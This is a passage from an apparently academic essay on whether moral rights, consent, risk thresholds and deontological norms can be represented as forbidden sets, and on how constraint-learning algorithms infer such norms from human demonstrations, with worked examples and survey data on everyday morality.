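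In 1914 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". As LSU Law quotes him, a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and the surgeon can't wait for an answer. Two extra bits in the state are enough to write this down:

$$C = \{(s, \text{operate}) : \text{no consent in } s \text{ and no such emergency in } s\}.$$

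So far, consent belongs in the history row of the scale with paying at the café, and the hospital already keeps the form.

A signed form isn't always consent. According to University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid only if it is voluntary and informed, and the patient has capacity. Suppose two women sign for the same operation after the same talk with the same surgeon. One has made up her own mind, while the other's husband told her the night before that he would leave her if she refused. A bedside recording would be the same for both women.

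Being informed raises a similar difficulty. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that consent requires the patient to understand what she is authorising, as well as being competent and free from pressure. A woman may nod through an explanation of a hysterectomy without realising that she will never be able to have children. Capacity, the ability to understand the information and decide, comes in degrees. Somebody has to judge how much is enough for the decision at hand, which is a little like judging whether someone has taken more than a fair share of the cake.

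A careful surgeon can add some of this to the recorded history by asking the patient to explain the operation in her own words and asking the husband to wait outside. The patient's answers are only evidence of what she understands and wants, but a learner could use them if surgeons routinely asked, which many may not. Encyclopedia.com's *Informed Consent* reports polls in which most American physicians took informed consent to mean a signed form or a disclosure of information. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can't forbid anything that a demonstrator did, so if even one of the surgeons it learned from operated with only a signature, it could not learn a stricter rule for patients in the same recorded state.

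Many people think nobody can waive the right not to be enslaved, even by consenting, so for that right the forbidden set should ignore the consent bit. Defenders of the *will theory*, who hold that a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, have trouble explaining such rights, as well as the rights of babies, who can't waive anything. The rival *interest theory* says rights serve their holders' interests. It covers both cases, but it makes it harder to explain why someone with a strong interest in a thing may have no right to it.

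### Whom a duty protects

Two builders own identical hillside plots, and each has agreed not to build higher than two storeys. The first made his agreement with Nadia, who lives uphill and paid him to preserve her view of the sea. The second made his with a trust that looks after the village skyline. His uphill neighbour also enjoys the view, but she is what lawyers call a third-party beneficiary, someone who gains from the duty but has no claim to its performance.

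As long as nobody waives or breaks either norm, both forbid the same act, adding a third storey. But Nadia can release the first builder from the duty, and the second builder's neighbour has no such power. If the builders add the storey anyway, the first owes compensation to Nadia and the second owes it to the trust.

The lost information is easy to state. Let $W(s,a)$ be the set of people whom action $a$ would wrong in state $s$. Leaving aside duties that nobody in particular is owed, such as a duty to give to charity, the forbidden set is

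$$C = \{(s,a) : W(s,a) \neq \varnothing\}.$$

Many different assignments $W$ produce the same $C$. If two sisters own a house and a tenant wants to knock down a wall, $W$ contains both sisters. When one agrees, she is removed from $W$, but the act is still forbidden until the other agrees too. A learner that stores only $C$ cannot tell how many people the tenant has to ask.

A modeller could add every possible waiver to the state, and the two builders' sets would then differ in the states where Nadia says yes. A learner could use that difference to tell the two norms apart if it had recordings of people giving and refusing permission. If it only had recordings of builders who stop at two storeys, both norms would fit them equally well, just as "help Carl" and "help your own child" did at the pool.

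Even $W$ may be too simple. A surgeon who operates on a baby without permission wrongs the baby, but the permission would have had to come from the parents. Valentini (2023) argues in *Rethinking moral claim rights* that the language of claim-rights has several meanings and is therefore ill suited to picking out one distinctive moral position. If so, a modeller would do better to record separately whom an act wrongs, who can permit it and who can demand repair.

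### Justified acts that leave a debt

Joel Feinberg introduced the case of a hiker who is caught in a mountain blizzard and will die without shelter, so she breaks a window and climbs into a stranger's empty cabin. Almost everyone agrees she may do this, and many people also think she owes the owner a new window.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right fits this pair of judgements. Someone *infringes* a right by doing what its holder has a claim against, and *violates* it by doing so without sufficient justification. The hiker infringes the owner's right but doesn't violate it. A forbidden set either contains breaking the window or doesn't. If it does, she must freeze. If it doesn't, her act has the same status as breaking into her own hut after losing the key.

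Later states can include the debt. If they record whose window she broke, the forbidden set can include leaving without a note and an address, just as it can include failing to apologize after a broken promise. But the set doesn't connect this duty with the break-in, so a learner would have to pick up the rule about notes separately from the rule about blizzards, and separately again for a starving man who takes a pie from a windowsill.

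Some philosophers, called *specificationists*, hold that every right contains its own exceptions, so the owner never had a claim against people who would otherwise die. On this view each right is absolute within a carefully drawn boundary, so it can very nearly be described as a forbidden set. Shafer-Landau discusses the inference behind this view, which is that if it was permissible to enter without permission, the owner's right must have included an exception for emergencies. Feinberg objected that nobody has fully specified even one right. This seems less serious for a neural network than for a philosopher, because the network might store such a boundary without anyone writing it out. Thomson's objection applies equally to both. If the owner had no claim, it is hard to explain why the hiker, and not a passing stranger, should pay for the window.

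How far the duty to pay extends is itself in dispute. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, describes an email that a computer glitch sends from someone's account, giving permission for an act that will cost her a lot. Say that the act is felling her oak tree, and that you fell it in good faith. Three plausible claims then conflict:

1. You wronged her, because she never consented.
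2. Anyone who infringes a right must pay at least part of the cost, and nobody else has the same duty.
3. It would be unfair to make you pay, because you did nothing careless.

Spafford gives up the second claim. Thomson accepted a duty to compensate but made exceptions, including for people who infringe a right blamelessly. The hiker at least knew the window wasn't hers, so she may owe something even if you don't. To record debts, a modeller therefore has to record what each person knew as well as whose property they damaged.

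### One violation in a hundred

A cost $c(s,a)$ marks an act as bad without ruling it out, so it seems better suited than a ban to representing infringement. But a budget constraint adds up costs regardless of how they arose.

Suppose a machine takes blood samples for research from patients whose wristbands show whether they have agreed. Each run is one patient, taking blood from someone who refused costs 1, and the budget is 0.01 expected violations per run. In one hospital the machine always obeys the wristband, but one time in a hundred the printer has wrongly marked a patient who refused as willing. In another hospital the wristbands are perfect, and the machine deliberately takes blood from a patient who refused in one run out of every hundred. The expected cost is

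$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.01$$

in both hospitals, so the constraint permits both policies and doesn't distinguish between them.

An agent that maximises reward will also use whatever violation budget it has left, so fewer accidents lead to more deliberate violations. If the first hospital buys a better printer and the accident rate falls to 0.4 percent, the constraint leaves room for another 0.6 percent. If extra samples earn reward, the best policy takes blood from six in every thousand patients, knowing that they refused, and picks those whose blood is most valuable.

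Adding up costs also leaves out how risk is spread across acts. If each death has a cost of 1, one act with a 50 percent chance of killing someone has the same expected cost as fifty acts with a 1 percent chance each. Lazar argues that riskier killings of innocent people are worse, other things being equal, because they show greater disrespect for the victim and do more to undermine his security. On that view, a death from the single act is worse than a death from one of the fifty, even though both have a cost of 1.

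The designer could combine the two kinds of constraint, with a hard ban on taking blood when the wristband shows a refusal and a budget for misprints. This handles deliberate violations well but leaves open what the machine should do when a smudged wristband probably shows consent.

A hard constraint against ever taking blood from an unwilling patient gives the unusable answer that the machine can never take blood from anyone, since any wristband might be wrong. Similarly, a self-driving car under such a constraint could never leave the garage. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* considers making toast, which carries a risk on the order of one in billions of starting a fire that kills somebody else. Doing nothing may not be safe either, since staying at home might break a promise you have forgotten.

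### Two skiers

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, divides the possible answers into three kinds. An absolute prohibition could apply to any action that might violate it, which would rule out almost everything. It could apply only when a violation is certain, in which case it would hardly ever apply. Or it could apply above some threshold probability $t$, as in the rule about how long Ruth may wait to pay her debt.

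Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against the third answer. In their example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, a different ten in each case, unless you shoot him. Your moral theory requires you to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose and absolutely forbids you to shoot one who doesn't know he is doing it. You can't tell which kind either skier is. Each has the same probability $p$ of being innocent, independently of the other.

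Let $p$ be 6 percent and the threshold 10 percent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

$$1 - (1-p)^2 = 1 - 0.94^2 \approx 11.6\%,$$

so you may not shoot both. One might answer that you should judge each shot separately. Then suppose you have only one bullet and can hit both skiers with it. Shooting them is now a single act with an 11.6 percent risk, so the theory forbids it, although two bullets would have had the same result.

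The same thing happens in a decision process. If the two shots are separate actions and the threshold applies to each step, the agent shoots both skiers. If "shoot both" is a single action, it is forbidden. A threshold for the whole run would remove this difference, but it would forbid the second shot whichever skier came second, so ten people would die because of the order in which the skiers came.

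Huemer makes the same point about courts. If judges convict a thousand defendants, each with a 1 percent chance of being innocent, the chance that all of them are guilty is about four in 100,000. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent can hardly support this court system, even though each verdict may be within the threshold for acceptable risk.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Each skier can object only to the risk that *he* is innocent and dies, and that risk is 6 percent however many bullets you use. In terms of $W$, the forbidden set becomes

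$$C_t = \{(s,a) : P\big(i \in W(s,a)\big) \geq t \text{ for some person } i\}.$$

This solves the problem of the two skiers, and it is a reason for a constraint learner to record who bears each risk, which an ordinary cost function leaves out. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Huemer and, in later work, Jackson and Smith point out that the puzzle returns when several acts each put the same person at risk. Huemer adds that the rule will sometimes protect the wrong people. With a threshold of 10 percent, it permits an act that exposes a thousand people to a 9 percent risk each, which would wrong ninety of them on average, but forbids an act that exposes one person to an 11 percent risk.

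Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a theory that judges each risky act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities cannot do all four of the following: give a verdict on every act, permit some risks of violation, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and give the same verdict to morally equivalent acts. These requirements conflict because a series of small permitted risks can add up to the same prospect as one forbidden act. A ban on every action above a fixed level of risk is a theory of this kind. Lee-Stronach also proves that some absolutist theories avoid the conflict, including ones that compare the available acts. A forbidden set can express such comparisons if the state records every available act.

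In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) rejects the idea that an act's rightness depends on multiplying probabilities by values. He argues that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that risk changes which act a person is performing. A truck driver could save days by crossing farmland where children often run about, too short to be seen from the cab. Crossing is wrong, even to deliver food to a famine. But in September, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the fields during the harvest, the driver with the food should cross. A learner could store this as a ban on driving blind where children play, without mentioning probability. Someone would still have to decide how well a rule must keep children away before the field no longer counts as a place where children play.

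Penalties work surprisingly well here if the agent's possible gain is limited. An agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, can gain at most $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in total. If the penalty for violating a right is 1,000, no reward can make a certain violation worthwhile, yet the agent may accept a risk of up to 10 percent when everything else it values is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes philosophers who represent absolute prohibitions in this way, with the same two numbers. The method can permit ordinary driving despite the small risk of violating someone's rights. But it doesn't forbid an agent to commit one violation now to avoid several of its own later, and it treats a deliberate violation on one day in a hundred like a 1 percent accident rate.

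### Rights that give way

Alan Gewirth thought that at least one right, the right not to be the victim of a homicidal project, holds whatever the consequences. Thomas Nagel, who also defends strong rights, allows that some evils are great enough to justify murdering or torturing an innocent person to prevent them. *Threshold deontology* generalises Nagel's concession: a right holds until enough is at stake, and then it yields. (This threshold measures the good at stake, whereas $t$ measured probability.)

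Such a norm can be written as a forbidden set. Let $B(s,a)$ be the number of lives that an act would save beyond the best alternative that infringes nobody's rights, and let $\theta_r$ be the threshold for right $r$. Then

$$C = \{(s,a) : a \text{ infringes some right } r \text{ in } s \text{ and } B(s,a) < \theta_r\}.$$

If the threshold for killing is 1,000 lives and the threshold for trespass is one, the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, but the hiker may break the window. Applying the rule requires a record of which rights the act infringes, whether their holders have waived them, and what every available alternative would achieve. Predicting what the alternatives would achieve requires a causal model, so the norm belongs in the causal-model row of the scale, even when the right itself would fit in the first row.

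The modeller also has to decide which goods count, since curing a million headaches may not justify a killing. Another decision is how to treat uncertain stakes. If killing someone has an 80 percent chance of saving 1,200 people and otherwise saves nobody, the expected number saved is 960. That is below the threshold for permitting the killing, even though the act will probably save enough people to exceed it.

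A penalty of 1,000 lives per killing gives the same verdicts as a fixed threshold of 1,000 when one killing is certain to save a known number of people, except for a tie at exactly 1,000. But an act that kills two people to save 1,500 passes the threshold and is still ruled out under the penalty, which comes to 2,000 lives. If an act will certainly save twenty people but has a 1 percent chance of killing someone, its expected penalty is 10 lives, so it is permitted. A forbidden set needs a further rule about how likely an infringement must be before it counts.

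Once the stakes pass the threshold, the act is no longer in the forbidden set. Killing one person to save 1,001 then has the same status as saving 1,001 people without killing anyone, and the set contains nothing about what the killer owes the dead person's family.

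## When behaviour reveals a constraint

Even when a forbidden set can express a norm, a learner still has to infer that set from people's behaviour. A man who spends his Saturday digging a flower bed kills nobody, steals nothing and breaks no promise, but a recording of his day is little evidence of rules against these acts, because he would have spent it the same way without them. Behaviour gives clear evidence of a constraint only where the constraint is binding, meaning that the person would have achieved more of what they wanted by breaking it.

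### The garden and the road

Suppose people can walk from a bus stop to a school by a shortcut through somebody's garden, worth −1, or by the road, worth −3 because it takes longer. Five people all take the road. As in Scobee and Sastry's model, each person's chance of taking a route is proportional to $e$ to the power of its reward. If there is no rule against the garden, the chance that one person takes the road is

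$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-1}+e^{-3}} \approx 0.119,$$

and the chance that all five do is about 0.000024. If the garden is forbidden, the road is the only route left and the chance is 1. Forbidding the garden therefore raises the likelihood of the data about 40,000-fold.

If the two rewards are swapped, the garden is full of brambles and worth −3, and the road is worth −1. Without a rule, each person takes the road with probability 0.88, and all five do with probability 0.53. Forbidding the garden makes it only about 1.9 times as likely that all five take the road, although they did the same thing as before and the owner may mind just as much.

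If the garden is worth $\Delta$ more than the road, seeing $n$ people on the road raises the likelihood of a ban by a factor of $(1+e^{\Delta})^n$.

| What the garden is worth compared with the road | Gain from five people | People needed for a 40,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 more | 41,500 | 5 |
| The same | 32 | 16 |
| 2 less | 1.9 | 84 |
| 10 less | 1.0002 | About 233,000 |

For most people on most days, killing a neighbour is like the garden in the last row. The little evidence that remains in such cases comes from assuming that people sometimes choose badly at random. Scobee and Sastry's full formula multiplies the reward by a number $\beta$, which is larger for people who stick more closely to the best route. As $\beta$ grows, the evidence for a ban grows without limit if the ban makes people give up reward, and disappears if it doesn't.

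Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sort the actions that an expert never takes along these lines. An action that would have earned more reward than the expert's own must violate the constraint, and they call the rest "non-critical". Many constraints fit the same expert's behaviour, so their method tries to recover all those that forbid no more than necessary. Non-critical actions therefore count as permitted, and a learner of this kind that observed the man in his flower bed would not learn a ban on murder.

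The opposite policy is to avoid whatever nobody has demonstrated. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes a trade-off between a learner that is too cautious to do much and one that seeks high rewards through states it knows little about. Its compromise is to discourage the learner from valuing an unfamiliar step above the closest demonstrated one. That may be sensible engineering, but it uses a default where evidence about the norm is missing.

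### Slack constraints in optimal control

Optimal control, the branch of engineering that works out the best way to steer a system, gives the same result without any random choices. Write the task as minimising a cost subject to a constraint $c \leq 0$. The constraint has a multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$, which measures how much the result would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. At an optimum, under standard conditions, the two satisfy *complementary slackness*:

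$$\lambda\, c = 0.$$

Zhang and colleagues explain that when a person is below a constraint's limit ($c < 0$), its multiplier must be zero, so a positive multiplier means that the person is exactly at the limit.

Take a driver who would like to do 70 km/h and whose cost is $(v-70)^2$ at speed $v$. With a speed limit of 50, the optimum satisfies

$$2(v-70) + \lambda = 0,$$

so she drives at 50 and the multiplier is 40. With a limit of 90 she drives at 70, the multiplier is zero, and the limit drops out of the equation. A recording of her at 70 fits a limit of 90, a limit of 120 or no limit at all. The learner can rule out only limits below 70.

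### People who avoid temptation early

An observer can also misidentify which states a binding constraint forbids, because safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the forbidden set from the larger set of states where violation has become inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove this as follows. Let $F$ be the forbidden states and $B$ all the states from which the agent will end up in $F$ whatever it does, including $F$ itself. An agent that stays out of $B$ also stays out of $F$, because $B$ contains $F$. An agent that never enters $F$ has never entered $B$ either, because it would then have ended up in $F$. The same policies therefore satisfy both constraints, so the same policies are best under each, whatever the reward.

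The experiment used simulated cars that had to drive round a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. One car could turn and change speed sharply, and the other was sluggish. The forbidden set learned from the agile car nearly matched the obstacle itself. The set learned from the sluggish car was larger, because it included positions from which that car could no longer turn away in time. A ban learned from the agile car also works for the sluggish one, which can plan ahead to respect it, but a ban learned from the sluggish car keeps the agile one out of places where it would be safe.

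Some moral cases fit the theorem exactly. Someone who has promised to be in two distant towns at noon must break one of those promises, so careful people decline the second invitation. A learner that watches only careful people can't tell a ban on breaking promises from a ban on accepting conflicting invitations.

Temptation is a slightly different case. Suppose a man who has often gambled away his rent at a casino near work now walks home a longer way. Gambling isn't inevitable in the theorem's sense, since he could walk past the door, but he plans around his weakness much as the sluggish car's driver plans around the steering. His recordings look as if the casino's street were forbidden, so the learner bans the street. A ban on staking the rent would then remove no further routes, so adding it wouldn't increase the likelihood.

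If the learner then passes the ban on to his sister, who has never cared for cards, she has to make a pointless detour. The learner also has no recording of him standing at the table with the rent in his pocket and walking away, so it can't tell whether betting spare change would have been wrong, or only betting the rent.

Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning a separate constraint from each of several systems that move differently and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. The moral counterpart would be to watch people with different weaknesses. A woman who enjoys betting but knows when to stop might walk down the same street, put five pounds on red and go home with her rent. She and the man both avoid staking the rent, but only he avoids the street.

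### Norms that agree on every recorded case

If two norms forbid the same acts in every recorded situation, as "help Carl" and "help your own child" did at the pool, the recordings are equally likely under both. By Bayes' rule, the recordings therefore don't change the learner's preference between the two norms.

Suppose a constraint-learning algorithm is given data on drivers braking for people who are crossing the road. Braking delays the driver, so the constraint is binding and easy to find. But "do not kill anyone" and "do not let anyone die whom you could save" both require the drivers to brake. As long as a driver's own car is the only danger to anyone, the two norms forbid the same thing, so even ten thousand hours of braking at crossings would not change the odds between them.

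Only the second norm requires a driver to stop for a stranger bleeding at the roadside. If stopping reduces a driver's reward by two units, each driver who stops multiplies the odds in favour of that norm by 8.4. If the learner assumes that nobody breaks the norm, a single driver who carries on rules it out.

Behaviour can also fail to reveal whether a norm forbids only intended killing or foreseen killing as well. In one hospice, an ordinary dose of morphine controls every patient's pain. A far larger dose would kill the patient and free a bed that the hospice badly needs, but no doctor ever gives one. "Never give a dose in order to kill" and "never give a dose that you expect to kill" both forbid it, because a doctor there would have no other reason to give a lethal dose. The two norms differ only when a patient's pain can't be relieved without a lethal dose.

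A recording of such a patient would help reveal the constraint, provided the recorded state includes the pain. McMahan's two pilots have identical recorded states and actions, so more recordings would not help distinguish them.

### A rule or a lack of desire

This arithmetic assumes that the rewards are known. A woman visits a shop five times and never steals anything. If a chocolate bar is worth two units of reward to her, these visits raise the likelihood of a rule against theft 40,000-fold. If it is worth minus two units, they don't even double it. The recordings are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether she is following a rule or simply doesn't want chocolate.

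Many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason constraint learners generally assume they can observe the reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay made the same assumption in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) for a similar reason. If a learner treats a constraint as one more penalty in an unknown reward, it can't tell whether a person moved a certain way to avoid the penalty or because the movement suited their other aims.

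A learner also cannot fully recover people's desires by watching them obey. In an example from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert has two actions and may take the second at most three quarters of the time. If she would otherwise take it more often, she takes it exactly three quarters of the time, and she would do the same if its reward were higher. The learner therefore cannot tell whether she wants it slightly more than the limit allows or much more.

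Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a slightly wrong reward by replacing the true reward in their method with a neural network trained to predict it. Across five simulated robots, the policies broke the constraints about two to six times as often as with the true reward. For one four-legged robot, violations rose from 15 to 89 steps per thousand. Training the network to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value reduced this to 67, but that requires the true reward, which a learner of moral norms doesn't have.

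A learner can sometimes estimate desires in a place where the norm doesn't apply, as Scobee and Sastry did by recording walks across an empty floor before they added the obstacle. Purchases could also help show what someone wants. If the woman often pays £2 for a chocolate bar she could have slipped into her bag, she evidently wants it, and stealing it would have left her £2 better off. But she may be paying because of the camera above the shelf. The reward has to include the punishment she expects for stealing, or the learner will treat her fear of being caught as a moral rule.

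### Mistakes, kindness and lapses

People also miss better options because they don't know about them. A commuter who has never noticed the gap in the hedge takes the road, and a learner that assumes he knows about the gap will infer that crossing the garden is forbidden. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) says its own method would probably explain a poor demonstration in the same way, by finding some constraint that makes it optimal.

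*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes a similar error. The learner assumes that the expert follows a known controller except where safety requires something else. If the expert departs from the controller for any other reason, the learner adds safe states that the controller would have visited to the forbidden set. Kindness could mislead a learner of moral norms in the same way. A woman who gives up her seat to anyone who boards the train, fit or frail, gains nothing that a simple reward function counts, so the learner may conclude that keeping a seat is wrong.

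As a precaution, Chou and colleagues can allow for some waste by assuming that a demonstration takes at most $1+\delta$ times as long as the best permitted route. With $\delta = 0.25$, a ten-minute walk implies that any route of less than eight minutes breaks a rule, because $10/1.25 = 8$. A nine-minute route may be permitted, since the walker may not have bothered to find it. A learner that allows for more waste can infer fewer bans.

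Lapses cause the opposite error. Under Scobee and Sastry's strict condition, a learner can't infer a ban on entering the garden if even one walker in a thousand trespasses. A learner of human norms has to tolerate some violations, and then it needs a way to tell a lapse from a permitted exception. The trespasser may have been careless, or he may have been rescuing a child who had fallen in the garden pond.

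### Simulating what people gave up

Zhang and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, tries to get more evidence from obedient experts by simulating what they could have done instead. It takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 versions with randomly altered actions. A model of the environment, learned from the demonstrations, predicts where each version would lead. The method treats a version as an example of forbidden behaviour if it would have received more reward than the expert did, counting an estimate of the reward the expert could get afterwards.

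If the expert chose the best permitted behaviour and the predictions are accurate, any better alternative must break the constraint somewhere. The learner therefore gets examples of violations without anyone having to commit one.

In four simulated mazes, the learned forbidden regions had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method scored 0.425. On the five robots, policies based on the learned constraints committed 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than policies based on the earlier method's constraints, although that method had also learned from 200,000 steps of lower-quality behaviour that could include violations. Zhang and colleagues found that, on every robot, at least 92 percent of the retained alternatives violated the true constraints.

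A learner trained only on the simulated alternatives rejected every step in a test set of mixed behaviour. One trained only on the optimality conditions for the expert's own steps usually accepted too many. Combining the two brought the share of accepted steps much closer to the true share, though the combined learner was still somewhat too strict on all five robots.

A violation may also take time to appear. One robot had to avoid running too far backwards. None of the retained alternatives broke this rule at the first step, but 83 percent were breaking it by the last. Small random changes can turn a walk on the pavement into a walk across a flower bed, but they are very unlikely to turn honest bookkeeping into a fraud that takes months of planning. The approach should therefore carry over best to moral norms about bodily movement, such as keeping a safe distance from cyclists, where a designer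 can say what drivers want and predict what would happen. For lying, the simulator would need a model of what listeners believe.

### Choosing where to watch

A learner can ask for demonstrations where it is most uncertain, rather than simulate violations. Qiu, Chiu and Chou's *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) extracts information about the constraint only from "tight" states, where the demonstrator is at the limit. The algorithm keeps a statistical estimate of the forbidden region and finds the point on its estimated edge where the estimate is least certain. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them is likely to touch the edge at that point. After the demonstration, it updates the estimate and chooses again.

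For a simulated quadcopter, the algorithm classified 99.2 percent of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2 percent when the starts and goals were random. On the hardest of three tests with a simulated wheeled robot, the figures were 99.6 and 94.9 percent. Random choices already did well on most of the space, and the improvement came mainly near the boundaries.

The equivalent for a moral norm is to put people in situations where they would gain by breaking it. Researchers could leave a wallet on a bench or give a participant too much change, but they can't arrange for someone to gain from a killing. They could describe such a situation and ask people what they would do. Philosophers do something close to this with trolley and footbridge cases, choosing the details so that two norms conflict. But people give up nothing by answering, so their answers lack the feature that made the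 five people on the road informative. Active learning therefore carries over well to minor norms with small stakes, but much less well to the prohibitions that matter most to deontologists.

### Many tasks and different aims

Watching people do many tasks under the same constraint also helps identify it. Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and mark every cell on a demonstrated route as safe. At least one cell on each more efficient route must then be forbidden. Suppose a more efficient route crosses three cells. If people on other errands pass through the first and third, the second must be forbidden.

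The same elimination could work on the features of an act. A salesman could have closed a deal by flattering a customer, rushing her and lying about the engine, but he let her leave. At least one of the three must be forbidden to him. Other recordings show him flattering some customers and rushing others, so the forbidden one must be lying. This inference assumes that each feature is forbidden or permitted by itself. It would be wrong if his rule were never to rush a customer he has just flattered.

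This remedy seems the easiest of these to apply to moral norms, because people follow the same rules against lying and stealing at work, at home and in shops. It also makes lack of desire a less plausible explanation. A person who doesn't want chocolate may well want a bicycle or an unattended £20 note, and if she leaves all of them alone, a single rule explains more than a list of things she happens not to like. The state still has to describe these situations in common terms, such as "belongs to someone else", because a learner that stores only positions on a shop floor has learned nothing it can apply in the street.

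*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, May 2026) drops the assumptions that everyone wants the same thing and that the learner knows what it is. Its experiment uses 20 generated routes across a small grid, half from travellers who prefer grass and half from travellers who prefer rocks. Neither type may enter water. The program receives the routes without labels. It alternates between sorting them by type of traveller and estimating what each type wants, and it bans an unvisited square if doing so makes the routes sufficiently more likely.

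In their comparison, the average squared error of the learned constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural-network method of Malik, Anwar and colleagues. Modelling the two types separately, rather than treating everyone as one type, lowered the error only from 0.0267 to 0.0233, which was less than the variation across the 50 runs. The program also banned some harmless squares that neither type had any reason to visit, but it did so less often with more demonstrations.

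Both types also disliked water, so the experiment didn't test whether the program could tell a ban from a shared dislike. A better test would include a third type that loves water and still walks round it. For moral norms, the people to look for are those who want to do what the norm forbids but don't, such as a hungry man who leaves a stranger's sandwich on a bench. Recording people with different aims helps because it raises the chance that one of them wanted to do the forbidden thing.

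Norms are harder to infer from behaviour when people disagree about them. Suppose five of ten diners never order meat. The other five do, so a ban that applies to everyone cannot explain the difference, and Shah and colleagues' method would attribute it to taste. That is correct for a diner who dislikes bacon, but not for one who loves it and abstains because they think eating it is wrong.

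## How often behaviour comes near a moral boundary

A diner who loves bacon but turns it down gives a constraint learner good evidence, but only if the refusal is recorded. Surveys of daily life give a rough idea of how often such moments occur, although they measured something slightly different.

In *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Of 13,240 responses, 28.9 percent reported one: 15.3 percent reported a moral act, such as helping a lost tourist, and 13.6 percent an immoral act, such as smoking in a car full of children.

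Other people committed most of the 1,799 immoral acts. *Moral punishment in everyday life* (Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues, 2018) used the same data to study the desire to punish, and its figures allow a breakdown of these acts.

| How the participant came across the immoral act | Reports | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Was the target of it | 165 | 1.2% |
| Witnessed it | 317 | 2.4% |
| Heard about it | 878 | 6.6% |
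| Committed it, or gave no data on punishment | 439 | 3.3% |

Participants admitted to an immoral act of their own in at most 3.3 percent of responses. According to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), they were about three times as likely to report doing something good as something bad, but they heard about other people's bad deeds 2.5 times as often as their good ones. Pacific Standard quotes the psychologist Jesse Graham, who concluded that moral life consists largely of noting one's own good deeds and gossiping about other people's bad ones. All these figures depend on what people notice and are willing to admit.

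None of the available answers fits a temptation that someone resisted. Suppose a woman thinks about padding her expenses claim and then enters the true figure. She probably wouldn't call that a moral act, so she would answer "none of the above". Yet a constraint learner needs recordings of behaviour like hers, because she gave up money to comply. It can learn little about what is forbidden from a recording of someone helping a tourist.

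An earlier study did ask about temptation. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave beepers to 205 adults for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. As In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation* summarises this research, people feel some desire about half the time they are awake, about a third of those desires conflict with another goal, and people give in to about one in six of the conflicting ones. Multiplying these gives

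$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac56 \approx 0.14,$$

so people are successfully resisting a desire about 14 percent of the time. (*Self-control in daily life* cites higher figures for how often people feel desires, between 64 and 73 percent.)

Most of this evidence concerns personal goals rather than duties to others. *Self-control in daily life* lists eating healthily, staying faithful to a spouse, saving money and finishing work, and only fidelity is clearly a duty to someone else. A man on a diet who refuses cake gives up something he wants, which is the behaviour a constraint learner requires, but the learner cannot tell from his behaviour that eating the cake would have wronged nobody.

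### How long to wait for one useful case

Suppose a learner has to choose between a narrow norm, "do not harm anyone", and a wide one, "do not harm anyone or let anyone come to harm that you could prevent". It needs a case in which somebody could prevent a harm but would lose something by doing so, like the driver who sees a stranger bleeding at the roadside. The 2014 survey allows a rough estimate of how many days of recording would contain one, given these assumptions:

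1. The reports are accurate and typical of the twelve hours from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., and nothing relevant happens at night. A person then witnesses an immoral act in about $12 \times 317/13{,}240 \approx 0.29$ hours per day.
2. A third of these acts harm somebody. (About half of all the events in the survey concerned care or harm, but good deeds made up a large share of those.)
3. The witness could have stopped one in ten of the harmful acts.
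4. In half of those cases, stepping in would have cost the witness something.
5. The recorded state includes the harm, the chance to stop it and the cost.

The expected number of useful cases per day is then

$$12 \times \frac{317}{13{,}240} \times \frac13 \times \frac1{10} \times \frac12 \approx 0.0048,$$

or one case every 210 days.

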